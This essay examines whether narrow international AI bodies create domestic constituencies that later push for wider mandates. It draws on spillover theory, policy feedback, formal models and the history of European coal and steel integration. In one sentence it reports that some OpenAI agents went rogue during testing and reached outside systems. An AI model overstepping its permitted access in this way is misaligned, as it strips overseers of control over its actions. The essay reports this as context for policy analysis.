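# Do narrow international AI bodies create domestic constituencies that later justify broader mandates?

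## The question and the steps it assumes

An international AI body is an organisation through which several governments share work on artificial intelligence, such as assessing the science, testing models, agreeing standards or passing on reports of accidents. Its mandate is the set of tasks and powers that its member states have formally given it. Many proposals begin with a narrow body, one that has a single task or a few, because governments will agree to a modest organisation sooner than to a strong one. The designers often expect it to grow later. On one account, it would grow because its work benefits certain groups inside the member countries, and those groups then press their own governments for a broader mandate. Political scientists use the word "spillover" for the general pattern in which cooperation on one task creates pressure to cooperate on others.

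Suppose a dozen governments set up a body that only tests frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models. It can't stop a release or fine a developer. Five years later, developers have built its tests into their release schedules, audit firms have hired people who know its methods, and ministries without their own laboratories read its results before they buy AI systems. Then a finance minister proposes to close it. All three groups object, and some of them, now used to writing to their governments about the body, add that it should also investigate accidents.

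Something like the early part of this story is visible at the national level. The United States has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain has the AI Security Institute. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) that it was among the first companies to make voluntary agreements with them. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it credits their tests with concrete improvements to its systems, calls for a "strengthened" CAISI, and hopes that a network of such institutions will come to accept one another's evidence. *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* asks the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems. OpenAI is therefore lobbying for a body that tests it, but the main difficulty is establishing whether the testing led it to do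 so.

### What a narrow AI body might do

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review of forty-nine proposals for new bodies, sorts them into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating national policy, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, doing joint research, and distributing the benefits of AI or access to it. A narrow body takes on one of these, or part of one. The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the British government commissioned in 2023 with the support of twenty-eight countries and the EU, is a very narrow example. Its mandate lasted one year and covered only the risks of general-purpose systems, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). Other proposals combine several models from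 the start. The forum that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in July 2026 would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and open the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). A body's form matters here because it determines who deals with the body. A scientific panel mostly meets researchers and officials, a testing body meets developers, and a body that hands out access gains members who would lose something if it closed. The literature review leaves open what rules should govern changes to such a body's mission.

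### Four steps

The claim that narrow bodies grow through domestic support needs all of the following to happen:

1. The body does its work, and people outside it use the results.
2. Some groups gain from the work or come to depend on it.
3. Those groups organise and press their own governments.
4. Governments widen the mandate because of that pressure.

The body may not even be able to do its ordinary work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that developers give the British institute early access to models at their own discretion and can withdraw it at any time. A testing body that relies on voluntary access needs firms' goodwill before its work can earn any.

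Groups that depend on a body also have a much stronger reason to organise than groups that only gain from it. A developer that finds test results mildly useful would not much mind if they stopped arriving, but an audit firm that sells checks against the body's standard would lose its business.

The easiest assumption to miss is that groups that defend a body will go on to ask for it to do more. In the example above, the developers and auditors did both, but a firm can value a body precisely because it is weak, and lobby for it to survive without gaining power.

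Governments don't count equally, because international bodies usually have a major principal, the member state whose money and support matter most. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for stronger oversight of frontier AI, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 political leaders behind it. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. A constituency that persuades 22 governments but not the United States may still fail to win a broader mandate.

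The uncertainties also compound. If each step had a 70% chance of happening after the previous one happened (an invented figure), the whole sequence would happen about one time in four.

### Scope, depth, and two senses of "justify"

A mandate can grow in scope, when a body takes on new subjects, or in depth, when it gains stronger powers over the subjects it already has. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) addresses scope when it compares summits limited to the safety of advanced AI with summits that add other topics. The 22 leaders also want depth, because they want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. A body that only publishes assessments does not have the power of verification.

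Keeping the two apart matters because the same group can want one and resist the other. OpenAI's proposal for international standards, also of 21 September, is broad in scope. It covers capability measurement, incident reporting, human oversight of automated research, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Yet the company said that the standards would not automatically create licensing, mandatory review before release or approval requirements, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports. Twelve days earlier it had asked for mandatory safety requirements inside the United States, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). It is consistent to want binding rules at home and softer standards abroad, so support for a national testing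 body is little evidence of support for an international one with binding powers.

A second ambiguity is what it means for constituencies to "justify" broader mandates. It can mean that their pressure explains why governments widened a mandate, a causal claim that one can check by working out whether governments would have done the same without it. Or it can mean that the pressure is a good reason to widen the mandate. Either can be true without the other. Lobbying can produce a bad expansion, and governments may never adopt a well-founded one because nobody in particular stands to gain from it.

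Support from the people who use a body can be a reason to broaden its mandate, because they know where the mandate falls short. An auditor who works in six countries, for example, will notice if each defines an AI incident differently. Support from regulated groups also suggests that they find the rules acceptable. But the groups that speak up are a selected sample, because people who each lose a little, or who would have gained from some other arrangement, mostly stay silent. The body may also be captured, meaning that it serves the groups it oversees or pays instead of the public. Those groups' support for its growth would then be a reason for others to worry.

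On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals. OpenAI is frank about this private interest, but its argument is also a respectable public one, since a rule that binds every developer removes the penalty for caution. The argument still has to be judged on its merits, and OpenAI's support adds only some evidence that a large developer could comply.

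### Who the constituencies are, and what else might explain growth

A domestic constituency here means a group inside a member country that gains from a body's work and can press its own government about it. Regulated firms are the obvious candidates, and they say they want predictability. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* presents a clear review process as a route to timely deployment and contrasts it with an unpredictable bottleneck. Compliance professions also grow around the firms. They include lawyers, auditors and third-party evaluators, which are independent organisations that test or audit a developer's models. OpenAI has helped to found the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications that such evaluators can check systems against. If that work succeeds, many people will earn their living from the standards.

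National agencies press their case from inside government, where an international role helps them compete for staff and budget. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recommended that AI safety institutes around the world help to set standards through CAISI, which CAISI would presumably welcome. Scientists matter more for whom they meet than for their numbers. Pouget and colleagues favour a UN assessment that governments help to write, partly because the process builds relationships among policymakers and their will to act, and because the participants also take part in policymaking at home.

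Ministries in poorer countries may value a body for what it gives them. Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years when China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). A ministry that fills some of those places has a reason to want the arrangement to continue. Campaign groups fit the definition least well. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* argues for an international regime to manage the risks of AI and spread its benefits. A narrow body would give the institute a platform, but it was campaigning on AI risk years before governments opened any testing institute.

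Any of these groups may be present when a mandate widens without having caused it to widen. A shock, such as an attack or an accident, can change what governments will accept within weeks. Powerful states can expand a body because it suits them. The body's own staff and experts may push for more. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, urged governments at the Security Council in September 2026 to establish binding international frameworks, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He is both a scientist with a domestic audience and an officer of an international body, so his speech could count as pressure from a domestic constituency or from the body itself. A mandate may also grow according to plan. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* envisages a protocol that a core group of countries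 adopts first, that the parties improve over time, and that eventually applies everywhere. If such a treaty grew on schedule, that would be poor evidence that constituencies had driven its growth.

### Telling the causes apart

Four questions help to separate constituency pressure from its rivals, and the case histories in later sections come back to them.

- Did the group exist before the body? If so, the body did not create it. The body may still have made it stronger or changed what it wants, an effect that political scientists call policy feedback.
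- Did the group ask for the wider mandate before governments granted it? Support that turns up afterwards may help a body to keep its new powers, but it can't explain how the body got them.
- Did governments respond to the group? Good evidence would be a government that changed its position after its own firms or agencies changed theirs, or a draft text that moved after they lobbied.
- Did similar bodies without such a group widen as well? If they did, the cause probably lies in something that all the bodies shared, such as a common crisis.

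OpenAI is a useful test case because both the company and its support for international oversight predate the testing institutes. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) recalls that Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. They did so in May 2023, six months before Britain set up its institute. The institutes therefore did not create this supporter, though working with them may have shaped its later requests. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules after some of its own AI agents had gone rogue and reached outside systems during testing. Because the shock and the constituency's demand came together, it would be very hard to tell which had moved Congress if it passed such rules next year.

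### Who hopes for growth and who fears it

The hope that narrow AI bodies will grow into broader ones predates the current alarm. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) advised the UN to gain time by convening governments and others and building norms instead of rushing into enforceable regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lays out four institutions, including an international AI agency and an agreement on secure chips, and expects governments to reach them over years or decades. It draws a comparison with nuclear power, where states have built up domestic regulation over seventy years. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, saw the UN meetings in Geneva that July as a chance to begin building a global agency. Someone could share all of these hopes and still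 expect a crisis to cause that growth.

The most important opponent of broader mandates is the United States, which would likely be the major principal of an international AI body. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejects any attempt to build "a globalist scheme to control" AI, as quoted in The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that governments should develop their own institutions and cooperate by sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Some scholars object to the design of a broad central body. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, doubts that a single agency with a very broad remit could handle such different problems or manage members with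 such different values. Kerry and colleagues think a distributed network of bodies will adapt faster than a central one.

A government that fears a narrow body will grow into a strong one has a reason to refuse the narrow one. A designer who expects the body to grow therefore gives opponents their best argument if she says so. But if she keeps quiet, she is asking parliaments to approve something smaller than what she thinks they will get, and the support that later gathers around the body will be a weaker reason for enlarging it.

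## What theory predicts

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the political scientist David Mitrany advised governments to set up separate international agencies for particular jobs, such as running railways or air routes, instead of drafting constitutions for a world federation. He expected cooperation to spread outwards from these agencies. This theory, functionalism, is an early version of the idea that a narrow body builds its own support.

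In functionalist theory, states create an agency for a task they can't do well alone. The task determines what kind of agency they need and how much authority it requires, and they give it no more than that. As the agency does its job, the people who benefit come to trust it. They then accept, and eventually want, agencies for related tasks. Mitrany didn't confine this process to any region, and *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009) points out that he attached importance to changes in popular support.

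The argument is weak in linking public satisfaction to government decisions. Most people who benefit from an agency's work couldn't name the agency. This problem would be severe for an AI testing body, because many of its successes would consist of preventing accidents, and people don't write to ministers about accidents that didn't happen.

### Haas and neofunctionalism

Ernst Haas kept Mitrany's modest starting point but gave organised groups the role Mitrany had given the public. He developed his version, neofunctionalism, in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries shared control of two industries. Haas assumed that people in firms, unions and parties pursue their own interests and learn partly from experience what those interests are. In his view, membership of the Community had changed what interest groups wanted,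 and later what governments wanted. The constituency claim depends on an international body changing the demands that reach governments in this way.

Haas and his fellow theorist Leon Lindberg described several ways in which one shared task leads to another, and later writers named them. One of these, functional spillover, occurs when industries depend on one another so heavily that states can't integrate one and leave the rest alone. For instance, a common market in coal and steel works poorly without a common approach to transport, because raw materials have to move smoothly across borders. Similarly, an AI testing body might find that it can't tell whether its tests predict real accidents unless it also collects accident reports.

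In political spillover, the pressure for further integration comes from people in the member countries. Once a shared body makes decisions that affect them, trade associations and unions move part of their activity to the international level, and if they like the results, they support it. Lindberg put more weight on civil servants. The committees of the European Economic Community brought thousands of national officials into frequent contact, and he expected this contact to get them used to solving problems together.

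The body's own staff can also push for a broader mandate, which is called cultivated spillover. Haas saw the Community's executive as a broker that could get governments to trade concessions across related subjects. Lindberg noticed that the executive's officials also courted interest groups and national civil servants, and he thought the officials would gradually co-opt them. In practice these routes would be hard to separate. The testing body's staff might notice the gap in accident data and mention it to auditors, who then raise it with a ministry.

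Alec Stone Sweet and Wayne Sandholtz later developed a version of the theory that doesn't require anyone to become loyal to the body. In their account, businesses that trade across borders ask for a single set of rules because they prefer it to different rules in each country. They then test the limits of the new rules, and the resulting rulings make the rules more precise and extend them beyond what governments first intended. This fits AI companies well, since they sell the same model in many countries. But a company that wants a single set of rules may be just as happy with a minimal one.

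Haas at first thought spillover would be more or less automatic. He predicted that a European political community would emerge before the end of the twelve-year transition laid down in the Treaty of Rome. Instead, in 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, began a boycott that paralysed the Community. By the mid-1970s Haas was calling his theory obsolete, though in 2004, after decades of further integration, he wrote that it was "no longer obsolescent".

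Neofunctionalists' revisions to the theory are more useful than the original prediction. Lindberg added two conditions. The first task must be expansive, meaning that it depends on work in other fields, and the member governments must want to continue. The second condition weakens the theory, because if spillover happens only when governments are already willing, interest groups may be pressing for what governments would have done anyway. Arne Niemann added that a functional link between tasks has no effect until people find it compelling, which is more likely when the original goal matters to them and the new task is closely tied to it. He and Schmitter give the example of the European single market, where governments that wanted to abolish internal border checks had good reason to agree on visas and asylum as well, since a person admitted by one country could then travel to all of them.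 By this standard, a body that tests frontier models has a better case for taking on accident reports than, say, the effects of AI on employment.

Niemann and Schmitter also accept that neofunctionalism was never the general theory its founders hoped for. It assumes that member countries are democracies with developed, varied economies. Critics add that it assumes economic growth, which makes governments more willing to hand over powers.

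### What Haas found at the International Labour Organization

Haas had meanwhile tested his ideas on a body with worldwide membership, the International Labour Organization (ILO), in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964). Governments created the ILO in 1919 to set standards for working conditions. It should have been a favourable case because it has included domestic constituencies from the start, with employers' associations and trade unions voting alongside governments.

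Haas examined the ILO's main programmes, including labour standards, human rights and freedom of association, and found that the organisation had expanded beyond drafting conventions into technical assistance and hearing complaints that governments were suppressing trade unions. Members who supported this growth often wanted quite different things from it. But Haas did not find a general shift of loyalty towards the organisation, or much sign that its new tasks had bound governments together more deeply. A body can evidently take on more tasks without gaining the support that neofunctionalists expected to come with them.

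This is probably partly because many ILO members lacked the free associations the theory relies on. A trade union that takes instructions from its government can't put pressure on that government. A global AI body that included China would have the same problem. Constituencies can also turn against a body that gives them a seat. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supported the United States' withdrawal from the ILO, which lasted from 1977 to 1980.

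### Policy feedback, and constituencies as enforcers

Paul Pierson reached a similar idea by studying national policies. In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), his essay on policy feedback, he argued that policies change politics in two ways. They distribute money, jobs and access, which give people a reason to organise and some of the means to do it. Pensioners, for example, are a powerful lobby partly because the state pays them pensions. Policies also change what people know and believe, including whom they hold responsible for a problem.

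Pierson's argument is most useful for explaining the middle of the four-step sequence, where groups come to depend on a body and organise. It is less useful for the last step, because it explains the survival of policies better than their growth. Feedback may even keep a mandate from changing. According to *International organization in time*, a book about reform in international organisations, reforms bring increasing returns to the winners of past bargains, which makes it easy for fragmented organisations to fragment further and hard for them to reverse course. An audit firm that sells checks against a narrow standard is this kind of winner, and a broader standard might let in its competitors.

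*Why Comply?* (2005), by the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, describes a different role for domestic constituencies, which is to hold governments to international promises that no outside authority can enforce. Agreements create winners and losers at home, and people who would lose from a breach can punish the government for it. In Dai's game-theoretic model, a government's decision to comply depends on how much electoral leverage these constituencies have and how well informed they are. An international body with no power to punish can therefore still affect compliance, for example by publishing what governments have done. Dai illustrates the argument with the European agreements on acid rain.

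Dai's mechanism explains how domestic groups get governments to comply with an existing mandate, not how the mandate grows. Suppose a treaty obliges governments to share reports of serious AI accidents, and an international body publishes a list of the governments that did. Insurers in one country see that their government held reports back, and they complain until it complies. The mandate is still as wide as before. To widen it, the insurers would have to persuade their government to promise something new, and they couldn't accuse it of breaking a promise it hadn't yet made.

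Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, uses simple models to show that domestic political forces can defeat international cooperation, but that careful treaty designers can also use them to support it. He concludes that cooperation and democratisation reinforce each other, so more than one outcome is possible. A constituency mechanism that works among democracies may therefore fail to start elsewhere.

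Opponents organise too. Duck of Minerva (2013), a blog on international politics, describes a model by Stephen Chaudoin in which an institution first decides whether to announce that a government is failing to comply. Two domestic groups, one in favour of compliance and one against, then choose how much effort to put in. How likely the government is to comply depends on their relative effort. Chaudoin finds that the announcement matters most when the groups are about equally strong, because supporters who are much stronger hardly need the help and supporters who are much weaker lose anyway.

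His example is Kenya's 2013 election. The International Criminal Court had indicted Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto over their roles on opposite sides of the violence that followed the 2007 election. The shared threat brought them together, and Kenyatta won. The indictments seem to have reduced his support substantially in regions where it had been moderate, but they made little difference where it had been very strong or very weak.

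A reader of the blog objected that a new institution should help the side that wants change, because people who benefit from the status quo are usually well organised already and have little room to try harder, while their opponents start from almost nothing. The blogger replied that people rarely defend a position at full strength before anyone has attacked it. Both arguments apply to AI. Large developers already lobby heavily, but a developer that tolerates a weak testing body has had no reason yet to oppose a strong one at full strength.

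### Rival explanations of growth

Andrew Moravcsik agrees that interest groups matter, but in his theory, liberal intergovernmentalism, they exert their influence at home, before international bargaining begins. Economic groups shape what each government wants. Governments then negotiate, and those that need an agreement least get the best terms because they can walk away. The governments give some powers to a common body so that they can trust one another to keep the deal. In this theory, governments widen a mandate when the economic interests of the most important members change, and those interests would usually have changed even without the body.

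There are good reasons for this view. Only governments can sign a treaty, and de Gaulle showed that one determined leader can block the others. Moravcsik also complained in 1993 that neofunctionalists had no model of which coalitions would press which governments, and for what, and Lindberg had already conceded something close to this. Without such a model, it's too easy to look back at any expansion and find a group that wanted it.

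E-International Relations' *Explaining European Integration* gives the main reply to Moravcsik, which is that he traces preferences to domestic politics but leaves out the possibility that earlier integration changed them. An audit firm may want an international AI standard to cover more systems only because an earlier body wrote a standard and the firm built a business on it. If so, Moravcsik could describe the negotiation perfectly and still miss the body's part in it. The dispute is about whether the firm would have this interest if the body had never existed, which is a question of fact, though the answer is hard to observe.

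Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore's *Rules for the World* (2004) argues that the staff of international bodies have authority of their own, which rests partly on their expertise and apparent impartiality. Staff decide how to define a problem, and they tend to define it in ways that call for remedies they know how to supply. When International Monetary Fund programmes failed to stabilise a country's finances, staff concluded that they had to reach further into its domestic economy. These failures gave the Fund a larger role without any outside constituency having to ask for it. The staff of an AI body would have similar room to expand its role, because their definition of a dangerous capability would determine how many models need testing.

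This overlaps with cultivated spillover. *International Integration*, an encyclopedia article, notes that theories of regional integration have always drawn on certain tendencies of bureaucracies. But Haas's officials need to win allies in the member countries, while Barnett and Finnemore's can achieve a lot just by diagnosing a problem convincingly.

Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks expect growth in an international body's authority to provoke resistance. The early neofunctionalists had relied on a "permissive consensus", in which most people went along with European integration without thinking much about it. In *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009), Hooghe and Marks argue that this consensus ended once European institutions had enough authority to affect things voters cared about. National identity then began to matter as well as economic interest, and parties found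 they could win votes by opposing further transfers of power. French and Dutch voters rejected the EU's constitutional treaty in 2005 although their governments had signed it.

If they are right, a testing body avoids mass opposition only as long as few voters have heard of it, and it loses that protection when it gains significant powers. AI bodies may not have this protection even at the start. President Trump attacked a "globalist scheme" when no international body had the power to stop an AI developer from doing anything.

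### Seven things that can happen to a mandate

Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, dropped the assumption that growth is the normal result in *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* (1970), so that neofunctionalism could also account for bodies that stall or shrink. As Stumpf explains in *The further development of Neofunctionalism*, Schmitter classified government actions by their effect on a body's scope and its level of decision-making authority, which corresponds to depth. The right-hand column below applies his categories to an imaginary body that tests AI models.

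| Outcome | Scope | Depth | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Grows | Grows | The body also investigates accidents and can demand documents |
| Spill-around | Grows | Unchanged | Governments add equally weak arrangements for accidents and standards |
| Build-up | Unchanged | Grows | The body still only tests models, but developers must submit them |
| Retrench | Shrinks | Grows | It drops most of its tests, and governments bind themselves to the rest |
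| Muddle-about | Grows | Shrinks | It discusses every AI topic but can no longer publish results |
| Spill-back | Shrinks | Shrinks | It becomes an occasional meeting of officials |
| Encapsulation | Little change | Little change | Members renew the mandate with small amendments |

Encapsulation is the most likely of these in Schmitter's theory, according to Stumpf. Schmitter believes European integration has so far avoided it because each round of decisions left new imbalances that governments had to deal with. Haas, who taught Schmitter, built his own theory from European integration, which is therefore an unusual case by Schmitter's standards.

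The table also shows that the word "growth" is ambiguous. Something grows in five of the seven outcomes, including muddle-about, in which the body takes on more topics but loses authority. Anyone who measures a mandate by counting its topics would record muddle-about as a success.

### What would distinguish the theories

All of these theories allow for a body to grow, so growth alone doesn't show which theory is right. They make different predictions about who will act first, what the new tasks will be, and where resistance will come from.

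- If functionalism is right, public trust in the agency should rise before its tasks do, and the same need should produce much the same agency in any part of the world.
- Neofunctionalists expect the demand to come from people who deal with the body, after they have begun to deal with it. The new tasks should be close neighbours of the old ones.
- Policy feedback should be easiest to see when someone tries to cut a body back. Groups that didn't exist when governments founded it, or that had ignored it, should come to its defence.
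- Dai's model concerns compliance. Governments should keep their promises better where constituencies can vote them out and can see what they are doing. It contains no prediction about new promises.
- For Moravcsik, the timing should follow changes in the economic interests of powerful states, and the terms should favour whichever of them could most easily do without a deal. States with similar interests should want similar things whether or not they have belonged to the body.
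- Barnett and Finnemore's account fits best if the first draft of the new task comes from the secretariat and outside demand appears later or never. Only on their account should a body be likely to grow because its own work has failed.
- Hooghe and Marks predict that opposition will rise with authority, and that much of it will come from voters with no economic stake in the matter.

Real cases will often fit more than one of these theories. If staff draft a proposal, auditors endorse it, and governments adopt it when their largest companies also want it, the theories of Haas, Moravcsik, and Barnett and Finnemore can each explain the outcome.

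### Small first steps in formal models

Negotiators may also start small for reasons unrelated to constituencies. *Domestic reform as a rationale for gradualism in international cooperation* (Urpelainen 2011) models a group of states that can make cooperation easier for themselves by reforming at home first. The reform is burdensome, so each state would like to avoid it while the others go ahead.

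1. Each state decides how far to reform, with an eye to the cooperation that reform will make possible.
2. States that have reformed can now cooperate at lower cost.
3. If one state has shirked, the others can punish it by suspending cooperation.

States that have already reformed are less able to punish shirkers, presumably because reform has made cooperation easier for them and they would lose more by suspending it. Shirking at the reform stage is therefore especially damaging, so states limit each round of reform to what they can enforce, and ambition rises slowly. Reform goes further and faster when the group has more power to enforce it or includes fewer states. Gradual progress is most likely for public goods, because shirkers can't be excluded from them and the threat of exclusion makes enforcement easier. An AI body that controlled access to something valuable might therefore need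 fewer small steps than one that only made the world safer for everybody.

In this model, reform makes cooperation easier, so governments cooperate more, even if no auditor or ministry lobbies for the next step. Someone who saw a body start small and then deepen could easily credit its supporters for a change that happened because cooperation became easier.

Urpelainen's *A model of dynamic climate governance* (2013) is closer to advice for negotiators. Since politics rules out an immediate solution to global warming, he suggests a series of feasible "small wins" guided by a "big dream" of a comprehensive regime, and he applies the idea to technology agreements and climate finance for poorer countries. A small win should build the technological and political potential for something more ambitious. By that measure, a testing body that trained evaluators in twenty countries would be a better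 first step than one that hired the twenty best evaluators for a single office, even if that office produced better tests.

*Catalytic cooperation* (Hale 2018) specifies when early action makes later action easier. In the usual model of a shared problem, an actor's gain from contributing is the value it places on the collective result minus the cost of its own contribution. If the cost exceeds the value for nearly everyone, nobody goes first. Hale argues that climate policy differs because a contribution can bring private benefits, such as cleaner local air, and because some actors gain far more or face far lower costs than others, so a few will act alone. Their action can lower the cost or raise the benefit of acting for everyone who acts later, which Hale calls increasing returns.

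His own subject includes a small first step that did not lead to a larger one. Governments meant the 1997 Kyoto Protocol to be a beginning, but at Copenhagen in 2009 they failed to agree on what came next. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, by contrast, each country writes its own pledge, and the agreement provides for stronger pledges every five years.

AI testing seems to have increasing returns, since other institutes can easily reuse a method that one has developed. Increasing returns are much more doubtful for limits on AI development, because a developer that holds back may fall behind its rivals and then find it harder to hold back again. A body could therefore move easily from one kind of test to another without getting any closer to an agreement on limits.

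### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the main theories fit together. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented.

Let *m* be the number of tasks in a body's mandate, *a* the weight that its supporters gain each year from each task, and *b* the weight that its opponents gain. Then:

yearly change in net support = (*a* − *b*) × *m*

Each further 4 points of net support persuade governments to add one task. The body begins with one task and no net support.

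If *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, support grows by 2 points a year, so the first widening takes two years. With two tasks, the body gains 4 points a year, so the next widening takes one year and the one after that takes eight months. This is a simple version of Haas's early theory, in which every new task creates supporters who help to win another. If the pattern continued, the body would have more than eighty tasks within ten years, which is absurd, so something must slow the growth.

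If *b* = 3, supporters and opponents gain equally and the first widening never happens. The same is true for any *a*, however large, if *b* equals it. Listing all the groups that benefit from the body would not reveal this problem, because it measures only *a*.

Hooghe and Marks would say that *b* changes. Suppose it starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each new task, while *a* remains 3. The first widening again takes two years. With two tasks the yearly gain is (3 − 2) × 2, or 2 points, so the second widening takes another two years. With three tasks the gain is zero, and the body stays at three tasks permanently. For its first two years, this body grows just like the one that reached eighty tasks, so early growth is weak evidence of how many tasks a body will end up with.

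A shock adds support all at once. If an accident adds 4 points of support, even the body with *b* = 3 gets a second task, but its yearly gain remains zero and it gets no third task. A mandate can therefore widen once after a crisis even if the constituency has no net effect.

If *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 again, but one state vetoes any change, the body stays at one task and gains 2 points of support a year. After ten years it has 20 points, five times what the first widening required. If a newly elected government in that state then drops the veto, the body gets five new tasks at once under the rule above. Most people would attribute the expansion to the election rather than to the support that had built up over the decade.

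## Bodies whose supporters asked for more: coal and steel, ozone, aviation

A mandate may widen early because of supporters, a shock or a change of government. Historical records can sometimes separate these causes because they show who asked for what, and when. In the three histories below, groups outside government asked for a broader international mandate, and governments then agreed to one. Because these cases are favourable to the constituency claim, they can't show how often constituencies form, only whether each of the four steps leads to the next even when conditions are good.

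### Coal and steel

In April 1951 six countries signed the treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community. It covered only two industries but had real power over them. Its nine-member executive, the High Authority, could fine firms, break up cartels and tax production. A council of ministers checked the High Authority, which also answered to an assembly of national parliamentarians. Employers, workers and the industries that used coal and steel had seats on a consultative committee. In 1957 the same six governments signed the Treaty of Rome, which set up the European Economic Community (EEC) to build a common market across almost the whole economy.

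Trade figures give good evidence that the Coal and Steel Community did work that people used. *Orchestrating Europe* reports that trade in coal and steel among the members grew by 171% between 1952 and 1957, while production grew by 43% and trade with outsiders by 51%. Trade would have risen anyway because Europe was booming, but the boom doesn't easily explain why trade among members grew so much more than trade with outsiders.

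West Germany's trade unions are the best-documented group that came to gain from the Community. Their support began with a domestic deal. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer could not rely on two parties in his coalition to ratify the treaty, and union leaders were losing enthusiasm because the negotiators had left out the social programme the unions wanted. Early in 1951 Adenauer conceded equal representation for workers on the supervisory boards of large coal and steel companies. The union federation endorsed the treaty that June. The Community had not yet started work, so its work can't have caused the unions' initial support.

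The unions' later conduct fits Haas's theory better. They joined mainly to protect their members from harm. They held a third of the seats on the consultative committee, and two of the nine members of the High Authority were trade unionists. Membership let them compare wages across the six countries, which helped them in pay disputes, and the Community paid for workers' housing, with West Germany the main beneficiary. By 1957 the metalworkers' union, which had joined to limit the damage, was advertising what it had achieved there. The union had changed its view after dealing with the body, as the second step requires.

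Haas's most striking example was the Social Democratic Party (SPD), West Germany's main opposition, which voted against the coal and steel treaty and then, in July 1957, voted for the EEC. In between, its members sat in the coal and steel Community's assembly. *The French Socialist and German Social Democratic Parties* recounts how they and the French Socialists worked there to defend industrial workers. Haas concluded that experience had taught the SPD what the Community could do for its voters.

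Shaev (2018), in *Liberalising Regional Trade*, disputes that the SPD converted at all. Working from party archives, he traces its support for free trade and regional economic organisation to the peace programme it wrote during the First World War. Gerhard Kreyssig, an SPD economist who joined the new assembly in 1952, had designed a European economic community, with separate communities for coal and for iron and steel, while in exile ten years earlier. In Shaev's account, the party opposed the 1951 treaty because it distrusted French intentions and disliked a Europe without Britain and Scandinavia, and it returned to its older preference once those worries had faded. Willi Birkelbach, another SPD member, did tell his socialist colleagues in the assembly that they could easily agree on its practical business. But he said so in September 1952, the month the assembly first met, when members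 had very little experience to learn from.

Party leaders were also thinking about the West German election due in September 1957, and opposing European integration no longer seemed like a way to win votes. In March of that year, the SPD's leader, Erich Ollenhauer, told the party that it would look bad to refuse something it had always wanted in economic matters. The party had also never been united against integration, since several of its big-city mayors had favoured European institutions from the start.

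Shaev's evidence seriously weakens Haas's reading but doesn't quite refute it, because a party can hold a preference for decades and still need a few years of experience with a particular institution before trusting it. Shaev also does not think the old ideas made the vote inevitable.

Producers changed less. Haas reported that French steelmakers, who had campaigned against the treaty, learned to work with the High Authority and with steelmakers in the other five countries. But this cooperation did not mean they wanted a bigger Community. According to Shaev, a powerful coalition that included French industrialists opposed a common market when ministers began to discuss it in 1955.

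### What the unions asked for and what they got

The unions' written demands are very good evidence that supporters organised and pressed their governments. In December 1954 the unions used the consultative committee to pass a resolution calling for common standards of pay and social conditions. In June 1955 the six foreign ministers met at Messina and agreed to explore a common market. Two months later the unions held a conference in Brussels, where they asked for commitments to social progress in any new treaty and for a part in the discussions. Jean Monnet, the first president of the High Authority, set up an Action Committee of parties and unions from the six countries and lobbied through it. He refused to let employers' organisations join, so a former official of the body was choosing which of its constituents to mobilise.

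The governments kept the unions out of the negotiations. In December 1956, with a treaty nearly ready, German union leaders wrote directly to Adenauer and his ministers, but he needed them far less than he had in 1951. The unions won no seat on the EEC's executive, and their new advisory committee, unlike the old one, could not raise matters on its own initiative. The foreign ministers reasoned in part that the common market would itself improve living conditions and make social systems more similar. They were refusing the unions partly because they expected spillover, which the unions were supposed to help bring about.

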